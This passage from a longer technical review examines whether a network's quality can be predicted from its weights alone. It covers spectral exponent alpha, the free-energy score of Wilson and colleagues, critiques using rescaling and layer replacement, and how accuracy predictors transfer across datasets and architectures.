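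Theoretical work on very large networks trained to convergence makes the exact fit and the low-dimensional features plausible as idealisations. The rank assumption is harder to justify. Wilson and colleagues cite a result in which the outputs fit centred labels, whose rows each sum to zero. These labels span one dimension fewer than there are classes, and in that case WᵀW has a zero eigenvalue and F is infinite.

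### Equal eigenvalues get the best score

Someone who has only the weights still needs a value for λ. Wilson and colleagues choose the one that minimises F. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = m/tr(WᵀW), which is 1 divided by the mean eigenvalue. With this value the first term is always ½, and

F = (1 + log 2π)/2 + ½ log(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean).

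The constant is about 1.42. For eigenvalues of 4, 1, 1 and 0.25, the arithmetic mean is 1.5625 and the geometric mean is 1, so F is ½ log 1.5625 = 0.22 above the constant. Four equal eigenvalues would give the constant itself, the lowest possible value. Multiplying all the weights by 10 changes neither result, so at the best λ the score depends only on the relative sizes of the eigenvalues.

It measures shape differently from α, though. The exponent α ignores every eigenvalue below the cut-off, while the geometric mean is very sensitive to small ones. Lowering the smallest eigenvalue in the example from 0.25 to 0.0025 raises the excess from 0.22 to 0.78 without changing the upper tail. Widening the upper tail also raises the score. The best last layer under this formula has a flat spectrum, with class weight vectors of equal length at right angles to each other. This is hard to reconcile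 with the informal explanation, in which learning produces a few dominant directions.

### The test on ImageNet classifiers

Wilson and colleagues compared the score with top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses) for published ImageNet classifiers. They set λ from each network's own weights. The table gives Spearman correlations, which should be negative because lower scores are meant to indicate better networks.

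| Networks | Free energy | Squared Frobenius norm | Weighted α | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older weights: ResNet, VGG, DenseNet | 0.48 | −0.88 | −0.87 | 0.54 |
| Current weights, without dropout models and vision transformers | −0.71 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Current weights, dropout before the last layer | 0.00 | −0.42 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

The main result, a correlation of −0.71, is strong for a score computed from one layer, but it covers only the architectures on which the score worked. Wilson and colleagues left out vision transformers and networks with dropout before the last layer because neither group showed the correlation. They offer explanations, such as that dropout prevents complex correlations from forming in the last layer, but the derivation did not predict these failures. On the older weights, including the VGG networks, which use dropout, makes the pooled correlation positive.

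The older scores are no more stable. Weighted α ranked the ResNets with older weights perfectly, at −1.00, but scored only −0.20 after the publishers replaced those weights with ones from better training recipes. The free energy scored −0.90 and −1.00 on the same two sets. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the new recipes over-regularise the weights in some sense. The score for α itself has the wrong sign in both of the first two rows, since a smaller α should accompany higher accuracy.

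The comparison does not rule out the width of the last hidden layer as a confounder. Even random weights have a flatter spectrum when there are many more features than classes. For a random last layer with 1,000 classes, the Marchenko–Pastur distribution gives a free energy 0.46 above the constant with 1,024 features, but only 0.15 above it with 2,048. DenseNet-121 has 1,024 features and the more accurate DenseNet-201 has 1,920, so the score would rank these two correctly even if both last layers were random. ResNet-18 has fewer features (512) than classes, so its WᵀW has zero eigenvalues and the formula has to be modified. Comparing networks with equally wide last hidden layers would show how much of the −0.71 comes from training.

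### Following a network through training

The most impressive correlations come from a different experiment. Wilson and colleagues trained ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, without dropout or data augmentation, and saved the weights every five epochs. Training accuracy reached 99% by about epoch 25, after which the networks could only overfit or recover from overfitting. Wilson and colleagues report correlations of 0.927 and 0.984 between the free energy and the test cross-entropy. They used the last layer for CIFAR-100 and a convolutional layer for CIFAR-10, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes.

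The correlation here was very poor when Wilson and colleagues set λ from the weights at each epoch, which needs no data. The high correlations appear only if λ is fixed at 1 divided by the mean eigenvalue at the epoch with the lowest test error. Finding that epoch requires testing every checkpoint on labelled images, which already identifies the best checkpoint without the score.

Part of the agreement also follows from the choice of λ. According to the fits, κ hardly changed while ResNet50 trained, and the other parameters changed so that the spectrum roughly kept its shape and varied mainly in scale. If only the scale changes, the free energy is a constant plus (s − ln s)/2, where s is the mean eigenvalue divided by its value at the chosen epoch. This is lowest at s = 1, and is 0.15 higher at s = 2 and 0.10 higher at s = 0.5. So if the weights steadily grow or shrink, the free energy follows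 a U-shaped curve with its minimum at the epoch used to set λ, which is by definition the epoch with the lowest test cross-entropy.

The same algebra applies to a quantity that Wilson and colleagues present as a measure of overfitting, the "heaviness" h = κ/β, where β sets the scale of the spectrum. They find that test error is lowest when h reaches its theoretical optimum. But when the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, h is proportional to the mean eigenvalue and reaches its optimum when that mean is 1/λ. Taking λ from the best epoch therefore puts the optimum at that epoch. Their formula for cases where the smallest eigenvalue is larger gives the same result.

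The correlations still contain some information, because the two curves could have had quite different shapes away from the minimum. They show that test cross-entropy got worse as the weights moved away from their size at the best epoch. But cross-entropy depends on the size of the weights. Doubling all the weights and biases of the last layer makes the network more confident without changing any predicted class, so the cross-entropy changes but the accuracy does not.

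Two further results fit this reading. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for every layer of the CIFAR-100 network, although the theory covers only the last one. One would expect this if weight decay and training changed the size of all layers together. Wilson and colleagues also trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with randomly permuted labels, where no network can average more than 10% test accuracy. With λ fixed at 4.72, the free energy of a convolutional layer still had a correlation of 0.819 with test cross-entropy, so it evidently reflected something other than learned features.

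Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that they had to tune λ after the fact, and say the score could be used for early stopping if λ could be derived in advance. Until then, without data, the score can be used to compare finished networks, as in the ImageNet test, but not to detect when a network begins to overfit.

### Which way the theorem on κ points

To connect the free energy to heavy tails, Wilson and colleagues calculate its limit for large layers whose spectra follow the family of Hodgkinson and colleagues. They prove that each κ has one best ratio κ/β, and that at this ratio the free energy falls as κ rises. They also note that raising κ with β fixed makes the tail heavier. Together, these results seem to prove that heavier tails are better.

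The theorem holds the ratio of β to κ fixed, so as κ rises, the mean eigenvalue stays the same while the tail gets lighter. The moments that Wilson and colleagues derive imply that the variance of the eigenvalues divided by the squared mean is γ + 2γ/κ, where γ is the number of columns of the matrix divided by the number of rows. The table gives the results of their formulas for a layer with twice as many rows as columns, in the limit where the smallest eigenvalue is zero.

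| κ | Variance ÷ squared mean | Free energy above the constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Infinite (Marchenko–Pastur) | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The free energy is lowest for the spectrum of a random matrix, which has the lightest tail in the family. This agrees with the mean-ratio formula, which favours equal eigenvalues. Wilson and colleagues derive the same limit in an appendix and answer the objection that a random network should then generalise best. Random weights cannot fit a complicated training set, so a trained network cannot reach the Marchenko–Pastur curve. Among networks that fit the data, the free energy is lowest for those whose spectra are closest to that curve.

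On that account, a heavy tail is a drawback that comes with fitting the data. This could explain why heavy tails are common in networks that have learned something, but it also implies that, of two networks that fit equally well, the one with the lighter tail should generalise better. Martin and Mahoney's theory predicts the opposite as long as α stays above 2. Measurements on Pythia, a set of open language models, support the free-energy account. As the models' test loss fell during training, their κ rose and κ/β was close to its best value.

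## Can a good spectrum come with a bad network?

Martin and Mahoney's theory and the free-energy account favour different spectra, but both assume that a network's spectrum is informative about its quality. In November 2026, Mason-Williams and colleagues attacked that assumption in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*. They split it into two claims, that good networks have good scores and that networks with good scores are good, and tried to refute both by changing a network's weights while keeping all or most of its predictions the same.

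### Rescaling two layers

Their theorem uses the rescaling symmetry of a two-layer ReLU network without biases. Multiplying the first weight matrix by b > 0 and dividing the second by b leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it multiplies the first layer's eigenvalues by b² and divides the second layer's by b². The norms, their logarithms and weighted α all depend on scale, so some choice of b moves any of them above or below any threshold in a given layer, while the exponent α stays the same.

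For some scores, averaging over the layers does not lead to the same conclusion, although Mason-Williams and colleagues say it does. In the two-neuron network used earlier, the largest eigenvalues of the two layers are 10.19 and 41, and their base-10 logarithms average 1.31. With b = 10 the eigenvalues become 1,019 and 0.41, but the logarithms still average 1.31 because one layer gains what the other loses. Martin and colleagues averaged logarithms in this way when they tested published networks, so this kind of rescaling does not affect their log spectral and log Frobenius norms. It can change weighted α, which multiplies each layer's gain or loss by that layer's own α. If the two layers had α values of 3 and 2.5, the average would rise by 0.5.

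Batch normalisation removes this protection. It rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size, so multiplying the preceding weights by 10 changes the log norms but not the predictions, even if the next layer stays the same. ResNets and DenseNets both use batch normalisation.

The theorem's rescaling leaves the exponent α unchanged only because it uses the same factor for every neuron in a layer. For a layer of 512 neurons, one could instead choose 512 factors whose squares follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5, then multiply each neuron's incoming weights by its factor and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor. The network's outputs would not change, but the neurons with the largest factors would supply the largest eigenvalues, so α would fall to roughly 1.5, which Martin and Mahoney's theory associates with overfitting. Mason-Williams and colleagues do not use this exact argument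 against α but rely on experiments.

### The precedent of flat minima

The theorem adapts an older argument about flat minima. A minimum is a setting of the weights where no small change lowers the training loss, and it is flat if the loss rises slowly around it. Many researchers have attributed good generalisation to flatness. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that the symmetries of ReLU networks can turn a network into one that computes the same function at an arbitrarily sharper minimum.

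For example, suppose a network with two weights computes w₂ × ReLU(w₁x) and should output 1 for the input 1. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both achieve this, and they give the same output for every other input too. But the largest curvature of the squared error is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1).

The argument ruled out simple definitions of flatness, but flatness still correlated with generalisation. Two years later, the sharpness measure that did best in a comparison by Jiang and colleagues took the size of each weight into account, which largely cancels the effect of rescaling. Other corrected measures worked less well, and *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that rescaling individual neurons can still change them.

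*Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* draws the stronger conclusion that the geometry of the weights cannot cause anything, since rescaling can increase curvature a hundredfold without changing any prediction. This argument is about causes, so curvature could still be a useful sign of generalisation in networks that nobody has rescaled. Mason-Williams and colleagues extend the same reasoning to spectra, with the same limit.

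### Replacing one layer

For their main experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 of the MNIST perceptrons with five hidden layers of 512 neurons and then replaced the weights of one layer at a time. They either restored the layer's random weights from before training or drew new ones from the same distribution. Zhang, Bengio and Singer had found that networks often tolerate such changes in some layers but not in others. The table shows the average results. The last column gives the Spearman correlation between the α of the replaced layer and the test accuracy of the altered network, across both treatments.

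| Layer | α after training | Points lost by resetting | Predictions unchanged by resetting | Points lost by redrawing | Correlation of α with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 39.9 | 57% | 86.9 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 92% | 86.7 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 96% | 86.6 | −0.19 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 97% | 87.4 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 96% | 87.0 | −0.21 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 91% | 86.8 | 0.13 |

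Resetting layers 2 to 5 barely lowers accuracy, while redrawing any layer reduces it to chance. But the values of α look much the same after either treatment, and the correlations in the last column average −0.053. The per-layer correlations come from an earlier workshop paper by Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2025), *Data Free Metrics Are Not Reparameterisation Invariant*.

Any metric computed from that layer's 262,144 weights alone would fail in the same way as α, because the reset weights and the redrawn weights are random samples from the same distribution. The difference is that the other five layers adapted during training to the reset weights but not to the redrawn ones. A predictor that reads all the layers together, such as an NFN, could in principle detect this mismatch.

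Further measurements support this explanation. Mason-Williams and colleagues recorded how often the neurons of the original and the altered layer disagreed about whether to activate on the test images. Accuracy tended to be lower when disagreement was higher, with an average Spearman correlation of −0.776. When they gave the redrawn weights the signs of the initial random weights, the network recovered some of its accuracy, apparently because training had kept much of the initial pattern of signs. However, measuring the disagreement requires the intact network and test images, so it cannot replace α as a score for an unknown network.

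The resets preserve the network's function only approximately. The intact perceptrons misclassify 3.2% of the test images, compared with about 4.6% after layer 4 is reset and 9.5% after layer 2 is reset. The reset layer's α also usually rises, from about 4 to about 9, the median for a random layer. Both changes are in the direction Martin and Mahoney's theory predicts. The correlations in the table do not reflect this because they compare reset networks with redrawn ones and leave out the intact networks.

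### ResNet34 and a vision transformer

Published networks rarely come with their initial weights, so Mason-Williams and colleagues could only redraw layers in the larger image classifiers. They used a ResNet34 with 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet and a vision transformer with 79.1%, and redrew each layer ten times. The Spearman correlation between the new α and accuracy was 0.006 for the ResNet and −0.036 for the transformer. The table gives averages by layer type.

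| Network | Redrawn layer | α after redrawing | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | First convolution in a block | 22.6 | 2.5% |
| ResNet34 | Second convolution in a block | 23.9 | 36.4% |
| ResNet34 | Downsampling convolution | 6.8 | 15.8% |
| Vision transformer | Query, key and value matrix | 18.0 | 77.8% |
| Vision transformer | Attention output matrix | 13.3 | 77.5% |
| Vision transformer | First perceptron matrix | 16.7 | 52.8% |
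| Vision transformer | Second perceptron matrix | 20.1 | 71.8% |
| Vision transformer | Final layer | 14.2 | 0.1% |

The transformer loses only 1.3 points of accuracy when one block's query, key and value weights become random. Each block adds its result to the vectors passing through it, so the rest of the network can do without one attention step. These networks are still good, although one layer's α is far outside the recommended range of 2 to 6. Conversely, about 43% of the ResNet's redrawn downsampling layers had an α inside the range, but accuracy averaged 15.8%.

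Averaging α over the network does not help tell a good network from a bad one. The intact transformer has an average α of 4.29 over 50 layers. Redrawing a typical query, key and value matrix raises the average to about 4.6, and the network classifies 78% of images correctly. Redrawing the final layer raises it to about 4.5, which also looks healthy, but the network classifies only 0.1% correctly.

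In large matrices, α separates trained layers from random ones quite well, though it does not show whether the network needs the layer. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that α is unrelated to performance or training, but in their own measurements it differed greatly between trained and replaced layers. The layers of the trained language model Pythia-1B have an average α of 4.8. After the researchers reset or redrew its layers, the averages for the different types of layer were between 22 and 34, and no replaced layer had an α between 2 and 6.

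### Freezing the spectrum

Mason-Williams and colleagues tested whether a network needs a particular spectrum to learn, which replacing a layer after training does not show. They split each weight matrix into a set of input directions, a set of output directions, and the singular values, which alone determine the spectrum. They fixed the singular values so that α was 2–6, 10–12 or 18–20 in every layer, and trained only the directions. Accuracy was about 90% in all three ranges, with ten networks in each.

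This result shows less than it seems to. The fixed singular values came from random matrices selected for their α, and large random matrices of the same shape all have nearly the same spectrum. The difference between an α of 5 and an α of 19 comes mostly from where the fitting routine places the cut-off. The lowest α among the 10,000 random layers described earlier was 3.5, so the experiment probably included no hidden layer with a true heavy tail and an α near 2. All three groups were also more than six points less accurate than the ordinary perceptrons, a gap that Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute to the regularising effect of fixed singular values.

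In a second, more informative experiment, every layer started with all its singular values equal to 1, and only some of the factors could change during 30 epochs of training on MNIST.

| Factors that could change | Test accuracy | Average α at the end |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 97.5% | 34 |
| Singular values and input directions | 97.4% | 33 |
| Singular values and output directions | 96.5% | 26 |
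| Both sets of directions | 95.5% | About 100,000 |
| Input directions | 94.9% | About 100,000 |
| Output directions | 93.2% | About 100,000 |
| Singular values | 37.2% | 10 |

Networks whose singular values are all equal still reach 93 to 96% test accuracy, although their fitted α is huge and meaningless. Most of the learning therefore happens in the singular directions, which spectral scores cannot measure. Wang and colleagues likewise found that large singular values help only when they belong to useful directions.

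The spectrum does matter somewhat. Letting the singular values change along with both sets of directions lowers the error rate from 4.5% to 2.5%, a large improvement that Mason-Williams and colleagues play down. The free energy of Wilson and colleagues also ranks these two networks wrongly, because it gives the best possible score to the final layer with equal singular values, whose network makes nearly twice as many errors.

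The four networks with trainable singular values show the same Simpson's paradox as the study of competition networks. Within each run, α falls as accuracy rises, but between runs, the more accurate network always has the higher α.

### The influence of the starting weights

The fully trained network in the table is the strongest counterexample to the range of 2 to 6. It classifies 97.5% of the test images correctly with an average α of 34, and none of its weights were frozen during training or altered afterward. Its initialization was unusual because its singular values all started at 1, whereas those of ordinary random weights are unequal.

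Mason-Williams and colleagues built 41 starting spectra from each of ten random initialisations and trained the resulting 410 networks on MNIST. At one extreme all the singular values were equal, and at the other only one was nonzero. Before training, α had almost no correlation with accuracy. Networks that started with an average α between 1 and 3 failed to generalise and kept roughly the same α. Those that started between 3 and 6 learned well and stayed in that range. Those that started above 6 also learned well, and their α fell towards that range but did not always reach it.

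The higher α was at initialisation, the higher it was after training, and this relation became clearer when every fit for the first five layers had to use at least 50 eigenvalues. Mason-Williams and colleagues infer that good networks tend to have an α between 2 and 6 partly because people initialise them in similar ways. They acknowledge that training with SGD also pushes the spectrum towards heavier tails.

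Initialisation explains why ordinary networks have α in a similar range better than it explains why their values differ. For a 512 × 512 layer, the average α starts between 10.9 and 11.1 under all five standard schemes that Mason-Williams and colleagues compared. These schemes mainly set the scale of the weights, which does not affect α. If two networks start from standard schemes and end with different values of α, the difference comes mostly from training and from noise in the fit. But an α of 34 after an unusual initialisation is not comparable with an α of 4 after a standard one.

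### Predicting without causing

A score can predict accuracy within a collection of networks even if someone can change the score without changing a network's behaviour. If score and accuracy are correlated among 100 normally trained networks, rescaling or resetting a layer in copies of them doesn't change the correlation among the originals. A score meant to predict accuracy for every possible set of weights would have to be invariant to changes that leave the network's behaviour the same, but no score computed from the weights alone can meet that standard, as the relabelling of MNIST showed.

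The experiments show that an α between 2 and 6 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good network, that changing α does not by itself make a network better, and that networks can learn most of the task with a frozen spectrum. They also rule out α as a measure of how much a single layer contributes to accuracy. Resetting and redrawing the fourth layer of the MNIST perceptrons produce statistically identical spectra, but resetting lowers accuracy by 1.4 points and redrawing lowers it by 87. This matters for the theory of Martin and Hinrichs, in which a network's accuracy is approximately the product of its layers' qualities, each of which depends only on that layer's spectrum.

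Some methods use α for a different purpose, to find undertrained layers when setting learning rates. A reset layer with an α of 15 is untrained, but that doesn't mean the network needs the layer to be trained.

Wilson and colleagues claim that the older spectral scores are strongly predictive when comparisons stay within a group of related networks. None of the layer replacements tests this claim, because ordinary training doesn't produce such networks. The correlational studies do test it, and their results were mixed even within groups. The claim also covers fewer cases than it might appear to, because developers often prune, merge or fine-tune networks before releasing them, and a user who has only the weights may not know whether a network still belongs to the group.

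A very low α is also still a warning sign. Prakash and Martin treat 2 as a hard lower limit and the upper limit of 5 or 6 as loose, partly because it depends on the shape of the matrix. In the replacement and freezing experiments, the accurate networks that left the range had an α above it, and networks that started with an α between 1 and 3 failed to learn. Rescaling individual neurons could produce an accurate network with an α below 2, but ordinary training may rarely do so.

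### Replies from the authors of the spectral measures

Neither Martin nor Mahoney appears to have answered the critique directly by early December 2026. The closest to a reply is Martin (2026), *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, dated 5 November, which restates the theory in a way that avoids some of the objections. Martin divides each layer's eigenvalues by their mean and argues that the shape of the spectrum, not its scale, determines a layer's quality. Rescaling a whole layer then has no effect, but rescaling individual neurons still does.

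Martin describes the link between good networks and an α near 2 as empirical and offers two arguments for it. The first is that a power law with an α of 2 spreads the total of the eigenvalues evenly over scales, so the eigenvalues between 1 and 10 add up to as much as those between 10 and 100. With an α of 3, each such band adds up to a tenth of the one before it, which Martin links to underfitting. With an α of 1.5, each band adds up to about three times the one before it, which Martin links to a few directions dominating the layer. The second argument is that below 2 the average eigenvalue varies so much between samples that one training run no longer represents others.

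Neither argument addresses the finding that accurate networks can have an α of 34 or a frozen spectrum. The ResNet34 and vision transformer in the critique also have average α values of 3.4 and 4.3, well above 2.

Martin also uses a separate test for correlation traps, the outliers that remain after shuffling a layer's weights. In the MNIST perceptron that lost its accuracy after very long training, he reports that the traps appeared as accuracy began to drop and that α fell below 2 only later. The traps were therefore the earlier warning, but the test would not detect a layer whose weights had been redrawn at random. Shuffling those weights gives another random matrix with no outliers, so the layer passes even though the network's accuracy is at chance.

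The assumptions made by Wilson and colleagues exclude most of the critique's counterexamples, although their paper was published first. A redrawn final layer with 512 inputs and ten classes has a nearly flat spectrum, so its free energy is only about 0.005 above the minimum, although the network's accuracy is at chance. Their theory covers only networks whose last layer reproduces the training labels, which a redrawn layer does not. Checking that condition requires the training data, which users of weight-only scores usually lack.

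## Do the predictions carry over to other datasets and architectures?

Researchers have mostly fitted and tested their predictors on networks from the same zoo. A downloaded network can differ from those in a zoo in its training settings, dataset or architecture. Predictions stay accurate when only the settings change, but are less accurate when the dataset changes and least accurate when the architecture changes a lot.

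The ordinary test on the Small CNN Zoo already includes networks trained with new settings, but these settings come from the same ranges as those of the fitting networks. For example, no learning rate in the zoo is above 0.05, so the test doesn't measure how accurate the predictions are for a network trained at 0.5.

Some tests of this kind are easier than they look. DEMOGEN, a collection of larger networks that Jiang and others built to study the generalisation gap, contains three networks for each combination of settings, which differ only in their random seed. Their study did not keep the three together when dividing the networks into fitting and test sets. Unterthiner and colleagues found that the variance of the gap was about 10⁻⁵ within these groups of three, compared with 10⁻³ in the whole collection. A predictor could therefore get an R² of about 0.98 by recognising a network with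 the same settings in the fitting set and repeating its gap, without learning anything that applies to new settings.

### Values fail before rankings

A change of dataset usually harms the predicted accuracies more than the ranking of the networks. Boosted trees build their outputs from averages of the accuracies they were fitted to, so trees fitted to the CIFAR-10 networks of the Small CNN Zoo can hardly predict more than 56%, the highest accuracy among those networks. For an MNIST network with 97% accuracy, their prediction would be about 40 points too low.

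Unterthiner and colleagues saw this drift when they plotted predicted against true accuracy for networks trained on a different dataset. The more accurate networks still tended to get higher predictions. Testing a few of the new networks on labelled images would correct the scale of the predictions but give up the main advantage of predicting from weights.

### Networks trained on another dataset

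The table gives τ for the boosted trees that use the 56 layer statistics. Each row is a predictor fitted to networks trained on one dataset, and each column is the dataset that the ranked networks were trained on.

| Fitted to networks trained on | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
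| SVHN | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

Kendall's τ averages 0.91 when a predictor is tested on the dataset it was trained on and 0.71 when it is tested on another, so changing the dataset raises the share of wrongly ordered pairs from about 5% to 15%. Similar images don't seem to help. MNIST and SVHN both consist of digits, but the worst transfer is from SVHN to MNIST, and the best is from MNIST to the photographs in CIFAR-10. The predictors probably rely on general signs of successful training.

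These four collections are also unusually alike, sharing an architecture, a random seed and the ranges of their settings, and each contains many failed runs. Biases that have barely moved from zero are a sign of failure on any dataset. The τ values are computed over failed and working networks together, so they do not show how well the ranking carries over among networks that learned something.

Predictors that use all the weights have brought little progress here. Andreis, Bedionita and colleagues (2023), in *Set-based Neural Network Encoding Without Weight Tying*, fitted five predictors to one dataset at a time, tested each on all four datasets and averaged the results. These averages are too high for every method because they include the dataset used for fitting. Removing that dataset, using each method's known single-dataset scores, gives a τ of roughly 0.52 for a plain perceptron, 0.68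 for StatNN, 0.69 and 0.63 for two versions of the NFN, and 0.71 for their own method, SNE. The boosted trees of 2020 also average 0.71.

Of the two NFNs, the one with separate coefficients for each input and output neuron predicts better within a single dataset but has the lower transfer score. This makes sense because the fourth output stands for the digit 3 in an MNIST network and for cats in a CIFAR-10 network, so coefficients tuned to particular outputs are of little use on the other dataset.

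SNE cuts each layer's weights into fixed-size pieces, then uses attention to combine the pieces into one vector per layer and the layer vectors into one vector per network. When Andreis and colleagues plotted the network vectors for all four datasets, networks from different datasets were mixed together, whereas the NFN's vectors formed a separate cluster for each dataset. They suggest this mixing is why SNE transfers better, but its lead over the more restrictive NFN is only about 0.02.

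In *Diffusion-Based Neural Network Weights Generation*, Bedionita, Andreis and colleagues (2024) trained a model that generates network weights for a given dataset. Its samples vary in quality, and in one experiment they drew 50 sets of weights per task and reported the average of the best three. They also used an accuracy predictor to pick good samples without testing them. It worked for datasets that the generator had been trained on but did poorly on unseen ones. Predictors that also received information about the dataset worked well only with many networks per dataset.

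### Perceptrons of another width

The number of layer statistics depends on the number of layers, not their width, so a predictor fitted to narrow perceptrons can also rank wide ones. Unterthiner and colleagues tried this with their CIFAR-10 and SVHN perceptrons, which have 8 to 64 neurons per hidden layer. The table shows their average results for a random forest.

| Networks ranked | Average τ |
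|---|---|
| Same dataset, same width | 0.93 |
| Same dataset, twice or half the width | 0.78 |
| Same dataset, four times or a quarter of the width | 0.69 |
| Same dataset, eight times or an eighth of the width | 0.61 |
| Other dataset, same width | 0.60 |
| Other dataset, different width | 0.57 |

Even doubling the width raises the share of wrongly ordered pairs from about 4% to 11%. One likely cause is that wider networks start with smaller weights, so a value that is typical of a failed run at one width can be normal at another. Moving to the other dataset increases the errors about as much as an eightfold change in width.

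### From tiny networks to ResNets

Going from the Small CNN Zoo to the ResNet32 networks in DEMOGEN is a much bigger step. These 216 networks, 72 at each of three widths, were trained on colour CIFAR-10 images, and the best reach 100% training accuracy and 93% test accuracy. A ResNet32 has far more layers than the zoo's networks, so Unterthiner and colleagues used only the 14 statistics of the final layer, which every network has. They fitted boosted trees to the zoo's greyscale CIFAR-10 networks and applied them to the ResNets without adjustment.

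| ResNet32 width | τ with training accuracy | τ with test accuracy | τ between training and test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| ×2 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| ×4 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

The predictions are better than chance, but training accuracy alone would rank the networks much better. The 72 networks per width also come in near-identical groups of three, so they provide weaker evidence than 72 independent networks would. If each group counts as one network, the standard error of τ under random guessing is about 0.15, so the τ values of 0.28 and 0.32 are only about two standard errors above zero.

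The predictions follow training accuracy more closely than test accuracy, especially for the widest networks, which overfit most. The networks in the Small CNN Zoo hardly overfit, so a predictor trained on them cannot learn to recognise overfitting. Unterthiner and colleagues suspect that the predictor uses training accuracy as a shortcut.

### Architectures missing from the fitting data

Most of the predictors fitted to the Small CNN Zoo, including StatNN and the NFN, work only for networks with the same number and kinds of layers as those in the zoo. Neural Graphs can handle networks of other shapes, but only if the networks' filters are no larger than a maximum fixed before fitting.

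SNE has no such limit. Andreis and colleagues fitted it to networks with three convolutional and two linear layers, then tested it on the Small CNN Zoo, whose networks have only one linear layer. They compared it with Neural Graphs and with DeepSets, which treats a network's weights as one unordered set. They also trained a collection of transformers on MNIST, with about five times as many parameters as the networks used for fitting. The table gives average τ values.

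| Networks ranked | SNE | Neural Graphs | DeepSets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN Zoo, same dataset | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Small CNN Zoo, different dataset | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| MNIST transformers | 0.39 | – | 0.20 |

When the architecture changes, keeping the same dataset makes little difference to the predictions. DeepSets does as well as Neural Graphs on convolutional networks although it ignores the position of every weight, so much of the information that carries over must be in the overall distribution of the weights. Andreis and colleagues did not compare SNE with the simple final-layer statistics that worked to some extent on ResNets, so it is unclear how much SNE improves on them.

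When SNE was fitted to convolutional networks and tested on transformers, its τ was 0.46 for a predictor fitted to MNIST networks, 0.37 for SVHN and 0.33 for CIFAR-10. It ordered between 27 and 34% of the pairs wrongly, compared with 50% for guessing.

SNE did better on a zoo of larger convolutional networks from Schürholt and colleagues. When fitted to its original SVHN networks, it got a τ of 0.61 to 0.68 on this zoo. Schürholt and colleagues' compressed vectors, which were learned on the zoo itself, got 0.10 to 0.45.

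### A zoo of mixed architectures

CIFAR-10 Wild Park is a less demanding test. Its convolutional networks have up to four hidden layers and differ in number of channels, convolutional settings and activation functions. Predictors are fitted and tested on networks from the same mixture, so they must handle varied shapes but not an entirely unfamiliar design. The table compares τ on this zoo and on the greyscale CIFAR-10 part of the Small CNN Zoo, using values collected in *Finite Probes Suffice*.

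| Predictor | Uses | One architecture | Wild Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | Layer statistics | 0.914 | 0.719 |
| Neural Graphs (transformer) | Weights | 0.935 | 0.817 |
| Dynamic neural graph | Weights, in order of computation | 0.936 | 0.874 |
| Neural Graphs with 128 probes | Weights and outputs | 0.938 | 0.885 |
| Plain probing, 128 probes | Outputs | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| ProbeGen | Outputs | 0.957 | 0.932 |
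| HiddenProbe | Outputs and hidden layers | 0.965 | 0.940 |

On Wild Park, where architectures vary, Neural Graphs without probes puts about 9% of pairs of networks in the wrong order and plain probing about 6%, although the two do equally well on a single architecture. With probes, Neural Graphs does as well as plain probing, but no better. The scores of ProbeGen and HiddenProbe drop by only 0.025 when the architecture varies, while StatNN's drops by almost 0.2.

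Running the network helps because its outputs have the same form whatever the network's shape. In the two-neuron network used earlier, the first hidden neuron has weights (1, 2) and output weight 4. Suppose we replace it with two copies, each with output weight 2. For the input (1, 1), the output is still 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 22, and the two networks agree on every other input too. But the first matrix now has three rows instead of two, and its eigenvalues change from 10.19 and 4.81 to 11.41 and 8.59.

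A predictor based on the weights has to learn from examples, for every width, depth and filter size, that these two networks are equivalent. Both networks output 22 for the same probe. Running a network turns its weights into behaviour, so the predictor only has to interpret the outputs. The dynamic graph fits this explanation. It follows the order of a network's computation and, without any probes, does better than the fixed graph.

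*Finite Probes Suffice* fits a separate predictor for each benchmark, so its results do not show whether learned probes transfer between datasets or from convolutional networks to transformers. Some transfer seems possible, because much of ProbeGen's signal comes from the overall confidence of a network's answers, which does not depend on the names of the classes.

### Why attention weights are harder to use

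Transformers have a larger family of equivalent weights than perceptrons do. An attention head turns each patch into a query and a key, and the queries and keys affect the result only through their dot products. Suppose one patch has the query (1, 2) and another has the key (3, 1), so their dot product is 3 + 2 = 5. If we replace every query (a, b) by (a + b, b) and every key (c, d) by (c, d − c), the query becomes (3, 2), the key becomes (3, −2), and the dot product is still 9 − 4 = 5.

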